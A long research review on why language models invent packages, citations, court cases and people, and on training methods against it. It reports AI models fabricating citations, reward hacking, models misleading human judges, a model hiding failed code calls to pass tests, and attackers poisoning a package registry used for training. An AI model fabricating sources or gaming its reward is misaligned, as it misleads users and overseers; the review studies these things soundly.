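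The 9.37% is not the share of real cases that CourtListener lacks, because some of the unmatched citations are probably inventions. Naboulsi recorded legal citations with no match as unverifiable instead of fabricated, to avoid penalising models for gaps in the database. Naboulsi also warns that the study may undercount invented legal citations, because the language model could not search CourtListener and often settled a citation after a single web search. Such a search may show that a case of that name exists without showing that it appears in the volume cited.

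Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, describe a test with a known answer for each citation. They planted errors in 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before language models were in wide use. They added 300 statements that a language model had produced about cases, and checked these by hand against Westlaw, a subscription database. When they planted an invented case, they used it throughout the brief so that a checker could not find the error by comparing one mention with another.

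GPT-5, searching legal databases and the web, caught all the non-existent cases and 97.1% of the citations that gave the wrong case name. It caught only 18.2% of wrong page references within the right case, because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. A more capable model with the same access would have the same problem.

Catching every invented case is a strong result, but it doesn't show how often the system would flag a real case as invented. The dataset also can't show how likely a flagged citation in a court filing is to be wrong, because its error rate wasn't meant to match real filings. About a quarter of its 4,499 citations contain an error, a ratio Liu and colleagues chose to get a balanced test.

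The system also found more than ten mistakes that the original lawyers had made. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* at volume 216 of the Federal Reporter, when the case is in volume 276. *Vela* is a real case and no language model was involved, but a program that looked only at volume 216 would not find it.

If court opinions were easier to access, failing to find a case would be stronger evidence that it doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues contrast the United States with Canada, where a free database called CanLII covers every jurisdiction and holds most court opinions. They think Canadian courts can reasonably expect even people without a lawyer to check that a case exists. But CanLII doesn't allow automated access, so a checking program can't use it.

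### People

No list covers everyone, but narrower lists can test narrower claims. ORCID gives a permanent identifier only to researchers who sign up, so a missing entry is weak evidence that a researcher doesn't exist. A register of licensed lawyers is much closer to complete. If a model describes somebody as a lawyer licensed in a given state and the state's register doesn't list that name, the description is probably false, unless the lawyer is registered under another name. A match in either registry doesn't show that the person said what the model reports.

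Researchers have documented invented people less fully than invented packages or papers. The clearest example so far is "Elena Vasquez", an expert whom Claude models kept making up. Denny and colleagues give a more ambiguous example, the published reference with a real title and three wrong authors. One of the names looks like a garbled version of a well-known scholar's, and they found no record of the three people publishing together. Somebody may well have the garbled name, but a search can show that this person did not write the paper.

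### What would settle the question for each kind of item

A checker can tell whether a package name exists by looking up the install name in a current copy of the registry's full list, as long as the checker knows when the model produced the name. Raj and Sahu object that a listed package may still be the wrong one or a trap, but that is a question of whether to trust the package, which a more complete list would not answer. For a function, the equivalent list is the library itself, in the version the programmer is using.

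Proving that a paper does not exist takes more than a failed search. Denny and colleagues call a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no such publication and the reference also contains something provably false. One example is a first page on which no article begins. This can be checked because a volume has a complete list of contents, while the literature as a whole does not. A wrong page alone would not be enough, since people mistype page numbers for real papers. The rule will miss invented references that give too few details to disprove, so its counts are probably too low.

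An experimenter can sometimes avoid the problem by starting from things that don't exist. Naboulsi invented papers and cases to write questions about, then used a program to reject any whose title was close to one in Crossref, OpenAlex, PubMed or CourtListener, or whose meaning was too similar to a search result. In a trial, the program rejected all 30 near-copies of real papers and three of six papers that were only related to a real one. Rejecting too many is the safer mistake here, but the method only works for items the experimenter chooses, so it can't show whether a citation that a model produces unprompted is real.

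For a court case, the printed volume shows what is on the cited page, and the court's own records show whether the court heard a case of that name. Checking both distinguishes an invented case from a typing error like the one in *Vela*. For a person, the best available evidence is a list kept by whoever granted the post or licence, but there may be no such list for someone described only as "an expert".

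## Why models invent things that do not exist

If invented papers and wrong birthdays have the same cause, training a model not to make up papers addresses only one part of a wider habit. Researchers have offered three explanations. Models may guess because training and testing reward guessing. They may also have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar, which is sometimes wrong. Or post-training may teach them that answers with sources look better, whether or not the sources exist. More than one explanation can be true, but only the third would give invented citations a cause that wrong birthdays don't share.

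### Why a model trained on true statements still makes errors

Kalai and colleagues first prove that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, will produce some falsehoods even if every statement in its training text is true. The proof compares producing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true.

Imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text and the other half are plausible false statements picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. Kalai and colleagues count a statement as accepted if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The misclassification rate is the share of the test that the model gets wrong in this way. They show that

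error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model produces a false statement when it writes freely, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often statements in that group really occur.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it will produce that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. But the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the false statements split half of it equally. So each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

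Now suppose the model rejects some true statements. If it is well calibrated, the total probability it gives to rejected statements is roughly right. Each true one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up little of that total, at most |V|/|E|. The rest must belong to false statements, which the model will sometimes produce.

The bound matters most when false statements far outnumber true ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. It is also useful only when δ is small. Ordinary next-token training pushes δ down, because when δ is large, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. But a model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. A model that always replies "I don't know" never makes an error, and post-training can move a model toward that behavior. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations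 are inevitable only for base models.

This proof doesn't depend on names or registries, so it covers an invented title in the same way as any other plausible false statement. *Innovation* (2026) uses an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, which has no notion of truth. In that version, a model hallucinates if it produces a statement that never occurs in the kind of documents it learned from. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it named a real package that Wikipedia doesn't mention. Results about hallucination in this sense therefore don't directly apply to things that don't exist.

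### Facts that appear only once

A base model errs more often when true statements are harder to tell from false ones. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound, which is that the error rate should be at least about as high as the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

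The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts are missing from it. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. Similarly, if a birdwatcher's notes are full of species seen only once, there are probably many more that the birdwatcher has not seen. Capital cities appear often in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

The full bound subtracts some corrections as well as δ:

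error rate ≥ fraction seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the two corrections for birthdays total about 2 percentage points, so a fraction of 20% still guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% in a calibrated model. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum is less than 8%. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by others largely confirm the relationship.

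Invented references don't fit this explanation well, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People publish work to make it known, so a paper tends to turn up on its author's web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists. Few references should therefore appear only once, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum error rate, but something else must be producing many of the errors.

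Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database built from the same text, though they haven't tested this. They compare the problem to counting letters. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time, because it reads text in tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted 1.

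A request for references also differs from a request for a birthday because the model can choose which ones to give. The theorem about one-off facts assumes a single right answer, as a birthday has. But a model asked for five papers on a topic could name the five best-known ones, and a model asked for a suitable package has a similar choice. If it invents a title or a package instead, the reason may not be that it lacked a particular fact, because it may have had real titles or packages to offer. Different models also sometimes invent the same package name, so these guesses follow patterns in the training text and aren't random.

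### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests give it no reason to. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence threshold stated with the question. At *t* = 0.75 the cost is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Their 2025 version misprints it as 2.)

Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. Its average score for giving that answer is:

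right-or-wrong scoring: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

scoring with the penalty: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

Abstaining earns 0 in both cases, so the guess pays under right-or-wrong scoring and loses under the penalty.

The choice of score can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets over three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

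Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers helps somewhat. When Kalai and colleagues deducted a point for each wrong answer, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question without being told the rule and 0.18 when the prompt stated it. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, GPT-5 and the three other leading models they tested all scored below zero despite knowing the rule, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The models must also have overestimated how likely they were to be right, and stating the penalty in the prompt did not fix that.

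The experiment shows which version of a model a developer would pick under each scoring rule. It doesn't show that this kind of scoring caused the guessing, since Kalai and colleagues did not train any models under different rules. The questions were about facts such as dates in office, so any conclusion about invented packages or papers is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, since tests of code reward guessing in the same way.

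### How a model tells familiar names from unfamiliar ones

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some indication of what it knows. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such an indication in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an item known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

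They then examined the models with sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many components, few of which are active at once. Across all four types, one component was active mostly on the names of known things, such as the film *12 Angry Men*, and another mostly on the names of unknown things, such as "20 Angry Men". These components were clearest in the models' middle layers.

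Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the components affect the model's behavior by changing their strength while it answered 100 questions about unknown things. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the smaller Gemma chat model decline almost every time. Editing the model's weights so that nothing could write to that component made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly, but it sometimes made the model invent an answer where it had previously declined, as when it supplied false details about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

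Ferrando and colleagues found the components in the base model, but the same components also changed refusals in the chat model. This suggests that post-training did not have to create a signal of the model's knowledge and may have attached refusals to one that already existed.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model appears to decline to answer by default. Features for "can't answer" are active when it acts as an assistant, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. This can fail when the name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image-recognition paper by other people. The researchers found some evidence that Karpathy's name had suppressed the refusal, even though the model could not name a paper of his.

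That paper exists, so the answer misdescribes a real source rather than inventing one. The same failure could presumably produce a made-up title, so it is useful to explain false answers about named things in general, whether or not those things exist.

These components track whether the model can recall something, not whether it exists. Ferrando and colleagues tested them on 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" components were more active on these songs and the "known" ones less. The components may therefore respond the same way to an obscure real package as to an invented one. A model can also recognize something and still get facts about it wrong. Steering of this kind also works on Gemma 2 2B in Arabic, even where the model wrongly places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

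Some benchmarks use a model's answers to test whether it recognizes that something doesn't exist. HalluLens, which Bang and colleagues published in 2025, includes questions about invented things, such as animals and medicines whose names recombine parts of real ones. A model passes by declining to describe them. Jung and Gonen later found with their made-up names that whether a model refuses also depends on how the question is worded. Neither benchmark shows what happens inside the models.

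In all these tests the user supplies the name, and Ferrando and colleagues measured the signal on the name's last token. If the signal works the same way when the model writes a name itself, it appears only after the model has finished writing an invented name. That would be too late to prevent the invention, but a detector could still use the signal.

### Detecting inventions from the model's internal state

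Oscar Obeso, a co-author of the Gemma study, and colleagues built such a detector in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They used a language model with web search to label which names, dates and citations in long answers were made up. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict these labels token by token. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached an AUC of 0.90, against 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Probes trained only on these labels also picked out wrong answers to maths problems, which suggests that they partly detect uncertainty or error in general.

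Naboulsi tried the transfer in the other direction, and it failed. He trained a probe on the internal state of an 8-billion-parameter model, using 4,026 true and false statements from two question-and-answer collections. The probe separated new true and false statements with an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. On citations the same model had written, its AUC was 0.43. Probes on the other layers reached at most 0.53 on citations, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the failure. When Naboulsi trained 20 probes on shuffled labels, 30% of them scored at least as far from chance as the original probe.

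A probe that Naboulsi trained on about half of the model's citations did much better, with an AUC of 0.89 on the rest, which came from different questions. He also checked whether the probe was only detecting which questions were hard. A probe that estimated difficulty scored 0.52 on the same citations, so difficulty, at least as he measured it, accounts for little of the result.

This doesn't establish that invented citations have an internal signature separate from that of other falsehoods. The probe for general truth was trained on short statements written by somebody else, while the citations came from the model's own longer answers. Naboulsi accepts that this probe may partly have learned the format of its training statements. The maths result of Obeso and colleagues also counts against a wholly separate signature, although they used different models and labels. Finding the signal also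 doesn't show that the model uses it, and the same limit applies to the questions that Agrawal and colleagues put to models.

### What happens when a user asks for citations

Naboulsi's main experiments test the idea that training rewards models for looking well sourced. A model that learned to supply fake citations for this reason would be reward hacking, or scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal. There is some precedent in a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which Naboulsi cites, where models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people judging them.

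He wrote 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third about obscure but real works, and a third about works he had made up, for which any citation would be wrong. He put the questions to twelve open models from three families. Each family had a base model and three later versions from successive stages of post-training, so he could compare the same model before and after post-training.

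Each model answered every question with four different prompts, which produced 43,200 answers. One prompt gave only the question, and another also asked for at least two academic citations. A third added that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation. The last asked for a thorough answer of several paragraphs and did not mention sources. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and as not fabricated if it cited nothing.

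In post-trained models, asking for citations raised the share of fabricated answers from 34% to 74%. In base models, the same request lowered the share from 9% to under 1%. The contrast was about equally large in law, medicine and general academic research. Because only the prompt changed, the result shows that a few words can lead a model to invent things where it otherwise often would not.

The figures for base models are low because these models hardly cite at all, so they aren't evidence of careful citing. Only 5% of the answers from the base version of OLMo 2, one of the three families, contained a citation, compared with 76% from the final version. One of three models that Naboulsi added, a base version of Qwen2.5, did cite heavily. Its rate rose from 48% to 72% when he asked for citations, much as in post-trained models, and he doesn't know why. The rise in the post-trained models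 was almost the same with all fifteen models included as with the original twelve.

A request for citations might also lead to a longer answer, with more room for mistakes. When the prompt asked only for a long answer, 45% of post-trained models' answers contained fabricated citations, 28 percentage points fewer than when it asked for citations. The difference was 13 points in the analysis Naboulsi had planned in advance, which counted every database match as genuine. Length can't account for the whole effect in either analysis.

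In Naboulsi's analysis of fifteen models, asking for citations raised the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Much of this difference probably comes from the number of citations. Post-trained models cite more when asked to, and a single fake citation is enough to count against an answer. If each citation had a 30% chance of being fake, independently of the others, an answer with one citation would contain a fake 30% of the time and an answer with two would contain at least one 51% of the time. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the ratio fell from 6.75 to 2.28. This adjustment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of citation count from the effect of the request, because the request causes the extra citations.

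### Reward hacking or following instructions?

Naboulsi drew a more specific prediction from the reward-hacking account, but it failed. He expected post-training to raise fabrication most for obscure real works, where a model probably can't recall the right citation and faking one would increase its reward the most. Fabrication for those works rose from 5% in base models to 57% after the last stage of post-training. But it also rose for well-known works, and that increase was not significantly smaller.

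With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had predicted, so failing to detect it was weak evidence against it. With fifteen, the chance rose to 83%, at least by the ordinary standard of significance, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The larger analysis makes the extra rise he expected unlikely.

The timing of the increase is also hard to explain by reward hacking. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times higher after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times higher after preference training, and the final stage added no further increase. Most of the increase therefore came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers and its own answers are not scored. Rewards could still have contributed indirectly if the example answers came from models that had been through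 preference training.

Naboulsi also tested whether a careless scorer would prefer the post-trained models' answers. His scorer used only surface features of the citations, such as their number, format and how plausible the names of authors and journals seemed. On a family of models left out of its training, it preferred the final model's answer to the base model's 86% of the time. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. So the scorer rewarded quantity, and there is no sign that convincing detail affected its choices. Nobody had used this scorer to train the models, so the result shows only that such a reward would favour the post-trained models' answers.

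Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models may instead fabricate more because they are better at following instructions. The long-answer prompt rules out length as the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out this one. Better instruction-following also explains why fabrication rose for all kinds of question, since it gives no reason to expect a larger rise for obscure works. On the present evidence, it explains the rise at least as well as reward hacking does, and more simply.

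The results for the prompt inviting the model to express uncertainty also fit this reading. Only 32% of answers to that prompt contained a citation, compared with 68% for the plain question. The guessing account also predicts this difference, because the prompt tells the model that a wrong citation is worse than none.

### Do invented items have a cause of their own?

The main evidence that invention has a separate cause from ordinary factual errors is the effect of asking for citations, since the theory of base models, the scoring argument and the recognition signal all apply to ordinary facts too. Even that effect may not be specific to invention, because asking for a date also invites a guess. Naboulsi did not test whether requests for dates raise errors by as much.

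It is also unclear whether the result extends from citations to packages. A request for sources can prompt citations that the answer didn't need, but a program that relies on a package has to name it. An invented citation can impress a rater who doesn't check it, while an invented package usually makes the program fail, so a reward based on running the code would discourage inventing one. Any special incentive to invent citations may therefore not apply to packages.

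Naboulsi says that separating reward hacking from instruction-following would require changing the reward during training. Researchers could train two models identically from the same starting point, except that one would be rewarded for giving citations without any check that they were real. If that model invented more citations than the other, the reward would be the cause. If both invented them equally often when asked for sources, instruction-following would be the better explanation. Asking both models for people's birthdays would show whether the change in reward affected only citations or guessing in general.

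The closest existing experiment changed what models could gain by cheating, but it did not involve citations. Naboulsi reports that Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 tasks that they knew it could exploit for reward. The resulting bad behaviour spread well beyond those tasks. If rewarding unchecked citations has the same effect, it could make a model less reliable about things that no registry lists.

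## Training models against a registry or an interpreter

Developers can train a model with an existence check in two ways. They can look up each name in the model's answer and adjust how likely the model is to write it again, or they can score the whole answer and use the score in reinforcement learning. Researchers have tried the first with package names and the second with citations and general facts. Either way, the model might stop inventing the things the check covers but keep inventing others.

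### How adaptive unlearning works

Spracklen and colleagues took the first route with a method they call adaptive unlearning. Unlearning means removing something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Most unlearning methods start from a fixed list of things to remove, such as a set of private documents. Nobody can write such a list for invented packages, because the names are unknown until the model invents them, so adaptive unlearning has to find them during training.

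The researchers began with 20 programming tasks, such as writing code that turns a Python script into a syntax tree. They picked tasks for which the original model named at least one real package and at least one invented one. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The model writes several programs for each task and lists the packages they need.
2. A checker looks up every listed name in a saved copy of PyPI's index and labels it real or invented.
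3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, and holds the other words roughly where they were.
4. When a task stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords the task and the process starts again.

The third step treats different tokens differently. For real package names, it uses ordinary next-token training, which makes the model more likely to write the same name again. For invented names, it uses a formula called negative preference optimization, which one can write as

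loss = log(1 + *r*^β)

Here *r* is the probability that the model now gives the invented name, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and β controls the strength of the effect. Training tries to reduce the loss, which starts at log 2, or about 0.69, because *r* is 1. As the name becomes much less likely than it was originally, the loss approaches zero, so making the name even less likely barely reduces the loss further. An older method, gradient ascent, minimises the logarithm of the name's probability, which has no lower limit. Training can therefore keep lowering that probability after the model has effectively stopped giving the name, and this can damage the model's other abilities.

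The full formula adds the parts together:

total loss = 1.00 × (real names) + 1.25 × (invented names) + 1.00 × (all other tokens)

The first version of the method left out the last part, which looks unnecessary because the other tokens aren't the target. Without it, the model became much worse at coding and sometimes kept writing indefinitely.

One task asked for a fast web framework that supports two standard kinds of Python server. The original model tended to recommend two plausible-sounding packages that did not exist. During training, the probability of each fell towards zero, while the probability of `uvicorn`, a real web server, rose from almost zero to near certainty.

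### Fewer invented packages, on familiar tasks

Spracklen and colleagues tested the method on two DeepSeek coding models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. They measured the share of package names that each model invented and its average score on four sets of short programming problems.

| Training | Invented names, 7B | Coding score, 7B | Invented names, 16B | Coding score, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
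| None (original model) | 21.2% | 67.0 | 27.8% | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| Adaptive unlearning, reinforcing real names only | 12.1% | 68.1 | 24.1% | 64.0 |
| Adaptive unlearning, suppressing invented names only | 12.4% | 68.7 | 7.1% | 62.0 |
| Adaptive unlearning, both | 2.6% | 68.6 | 6.1% | 73.2 |

On the smaller model, either half of the method alone leaves about 12% of names invented, and the two together leave under 3%, with no loss of coding ability. On the larger model, suppression accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but used alone it lowers coding ability by 15 points. The full method lowers it by 4 points. Gradient ascent lowers it by almost nothing but leaves twice as many invented names as the full method. Spracklen and colleagues suspect that the larger model's design is the cause, because it uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters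 for any one token, so each part of the model receives only fragments of the training signal. They haven't tested this.

The test used 40 prompts, which ChatGPT wrote by rewording each of the 20 training tasks twice. The model had not seen these exact prompts, but it had practised the same tasks in several other wordings. The results therefore show that the training still works when a familiar task is reworded, but the test didn't cover what happens when a programmer asks for something new.

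Rewording the tasks during training helped. Without it, the smaller model still invented 10.7% of names on the test prompts (the paper gives 12.7% in another place), compared with 3.9% with six rewordings per task and 6.3% with ten. The number of times the model trained on each batch of its own answers before producing new ones also mattered. The rate was 13.8% with one pass, 4.0% with 14 and 5.7% with 20.

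None of these side experiments got as low as 2.6%, although the main run used six rewordings and 20 passes. For runs that hit a time limit, the researchers also reported the best-performing saved version of the model. The headline figure is therefore probably at the favourable end of what the method achieves. Still, a fall from 21.2% to 5.7% would remove nearly three quarters of the invented names.

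The coding scores are weak evidence of whether the new recommendations are any good, because the problems come from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short exercises, most of which a programmer can solve without installing anything. A model that replaced each invented name with a popular but unsuitable package would do well on both measures.

Spracklen and colleagues also measured how far the training had moved the model's predictions from the original model's, using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. For the smaller model, it was 0.08 on ordinary code and 1.42 on questions about packages. They cite this 18-to-1 ratio as evidence that the change is confined to its target. But the divergence was 0.99 on general instructions, much closer to the figure for packages than to the one for code. The measure doesn't show whether those answers got better or worse.

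### Earlier and gentler remedies

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models, then tried several ways to reduce the number of invented packages. They gave models retrieved information along with the task, had models check their own package names, changed how the software picks tokens, and used supervised fine-tuning. They report that these strategies reduced the number significantly.

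Fine-tuning is the only one of the four that changes the model. It resembles the half of adaptive unlearning that reinforces real names, since both show the model good answers without directly making bad ones less likely. With that half alone, the larger model in the later experiment still invented 24% of its package names. Fine-tuning on better examples might do more, but the comparison suggests a model also needs to learn from its own mistakes.

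A 2026 paper by Shuhan Liu and colleagues uses model editing instead. Editing methods typically change the parameters behind a particular association, for example to update the name of a country's leader. Spracklen and colleagues object that two well-known editing methods are built to replace one fact with another, while invented package names come from the model's tendencies. This seems a fair objection to correcting names one at a time, but it is weaker if an edit can change those tendencies.

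### When the registry is wrong

Any error in the registry becomes an error in the training. The most serious case is oracle poisoning, in which an attacker registers an invented name before the developer saves a copy of the index. Adaptive unlearning then reinforces the name instead of suppressing it. Spracklen and colleagues point out that this failure goes unnoticed, because nothing in the process distinguishes a malicious package from a legitimate one. They advise developers to train only on a copy of the registry that somebody has audited for malicious packages.

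An old copy of the index is safer from poisoning, but it lacks legitimate packages published since, so training would teach the model to avoid naming them as if they were invented. A newer copy includes those packages, along with any that attackers have registered in the meantime.

The effects of poisoned training could also outlast the attack. If PyPI removes a malicious package, a checker that consults the live list will stop accepting its name, but a model that has learned to recommend the package will keep doing so until someone retrains it.

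Checking against PyPI may also mislabel packages as invented when they are distributed only outside it, as Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge. The training would also discourage the model from listing import names as packages. Such names caused most of the false alarms that Churilov removed. Discouraging them might do some good if the model learned to give the install name instead.

### Running the code instead

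Developers who score programs by whether they pass tests already penalise many invented functions without looking for them, because calling a function that doesn't exist stops the program.

The penalty applies only if the program reaches that call. Suppose a program calls an invented function when a file is damaged, and every test uses an undamaged file. The program passes, and training reinforces the invented function along with the rest of the code. A compiler such as Rust's would catch the mistake because it checks names before the program runs. A Python program can also catch its own errors and keep running, so a model rewarded for passing tests could learn to hide a failed call.

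Packages are harder to judge this way. Python gives the same error for a package that doesn't exist and for one that isn't installed on the machine. If the training machine has a fixed set of packages, the model loses points for choosing a good package that is missing, so it learns to prefer the installed ones. Letting the machine install whatever the model names would remove the ambiguity, but the machine would also run anything an attacker had registered under those names.

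A failed run is also a less precise signal than a registry label. The label marks the few tokens that are wrong, while a failed test usually lowers the score of the entire program. The error message may point to a line, but an invented name isn't always the cause. A registry is the better check for packages and an interpreter is better for functions, so a developer who wants to discourage both kinds of invention needs both.

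### Rewards for citations that resolve

A paper's absence from a database is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Two recent projects avoid this problem by checking citations against the model's own search results instead of the whole literature. The list of those results is complete because the software records everything the model retrieves.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports. Every passage the model finds has an identifier, which the model must use to cite it. Part of the training score was a citation reward:

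citation reward = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × share of cited identifiers that exist

Another language model reads the cited passages and judges whether they are relevant to each claim and support it. A claim that needs a citation and has none gets no credit for support, so the model being trained can't do well by leaving citations out. But a report whose claims all cite real passages still earns 0.4, even if none of the passages supports its claim.

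After reinforcement learning, the model's citation precision (whether the cited passages are relevant) rose by 25.2 points, and its citation recall (whether the claims have the support they need) rose by 20.0. Shao and colleagues conclude that these gains came from the main reward rather than the citation reward, because when they split one training run in two and used the citation reward in only one branch, both branches performed about equally well. The main reward scores each report against a list of criteria that another model keeps updating. Those criteria can also penalise attempts to game the score, such as copying retrieved text word for word so that every citation matches.

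Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, used a stricter rule. They trained one model to write peer reviews of computer science papers and another to write the authors' replies. Both could search an index of about 593,000 papers. The whole output lost a point if even one reference did not match the title and identifier of a paper the model had retrieved in that session. The researchers reason that one fabricated reference destroys a review's credibility.

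The average score on this check rose from −0.82 to 0.86 for reviews and from −0.70 to 0.86 for replies. If a review with no unmatched references scores +1, as the range of results suggests, the share of such reviews rose from about 9% to about 93%. The model learned to format its citations correctly within the first 100 training steps, but the match between its references and the search results kept improving for most of the 800 steps.

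These figures overstate the fall in invention. Citing a real paper from memory, without retrieving it, counts as a failure, so some of the improvement came from the model no longer doing that. For the same reason, the low scores of the commercial models in the comparison (GPT-5.2 got −0.46 on reviews) don't measure how often those models invent papers. The training teaches the model to cite only what it has looked up. That is a good habit for a reviewer, and it removes nearly all opportunity to invent a reference, but it doesn't ensure that the review describes the paper correctly. Su and colleagues still occasionally saw fabricated citations and misattributed claims.

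Human judges preferred the trained model's reviews to human-written ones 85% of the time, and the original model's 80% of the time, even though most of the original model's references failed the check. A developer who trained only on human preferences would have had little reason to fix the references.

### Rewards that check whole answers

Broader rewards cover any fact that a search might settle, and most also give credit for admitting ignorance. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on questions people had asked chatbots. For each answer, a program picked relevant passages from web pages saved in advance, and a larger language model checked whether the passages contradicted the answer. The answer scored 0 if the larger model found any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

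"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always gets the maximum score of 1. The reward by itself gives the model no reason to answer any question. A second term in the training objective keeps it answering by penalizing it for moving too far from its original behavior. When the researchers made this penalty too weak, the model produced short, uninformative answers.

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, paid models for answering as well. They trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. A right answer earned 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

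2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

which exceeds the 1 point for refusing only if *p* is above 2/3. The models also earned up to 1 point for the share of statements in their reasoning that a collection of reference texts supported, and 1 point for the right format.

Both methods cut the number of wrong answers. The table shows results for Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model and the DeepSeek model that Ren and colleagues trained. Some of the percentages are calculated from other figures in the papers.

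| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (short factual questions) | Before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| | After Chen and colleagues' training | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | Before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| | After Chen and colleagues' training | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | Before | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
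| | After Ren and colleagues' training | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |

After training, the model attempted about half as many PopQA questions but lost only about an eighth of its right answers. If it had skipped questions at random, it would have lost about half of them, so its abstentions were selective. It had not forgotten the facts either, since it was right about as often as before when Chen and colleagues required it to answer everything.

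The SimpleQA result is weaker evidence. Ren and colleagues used 300 questions, so the accuracy of 1.7%, both before and after training, amounts to five right answers. A model that is nearly always wrong will give fewer wrong answers if it refuses more often, whichever questions it refuses. The test can't distinguish good judgement from general caution because the model had so few right answers to lose.

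Long answers improved too. When Chen and colleagues asked their model for biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims it dropped were mostly false.

Chen and colleagues compared their all-or-nothing reward with a reward for the percentage of claims that the search results support. Both reduced errors, but the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the percentage reward, and only to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward. With the percentage reward, the model learned to write vague, trivially true statements or to add correct facts that nobody had asked for.

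The all-or-nothing reward can miss invented items because it penalises contradictions, not a lack of support. Search results are unlikely to include a statement that a particular made-up paper doesn't exist, so an invented reference can pass unless the model adds a detail that contradicts them. Rewarding support instead would penalise invented papers, but also real ones that the search missed. So although this check covers far more kinds of falsehood than a registry does, it doesn't replace one.

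### Does honesty spread to what nobody checks?

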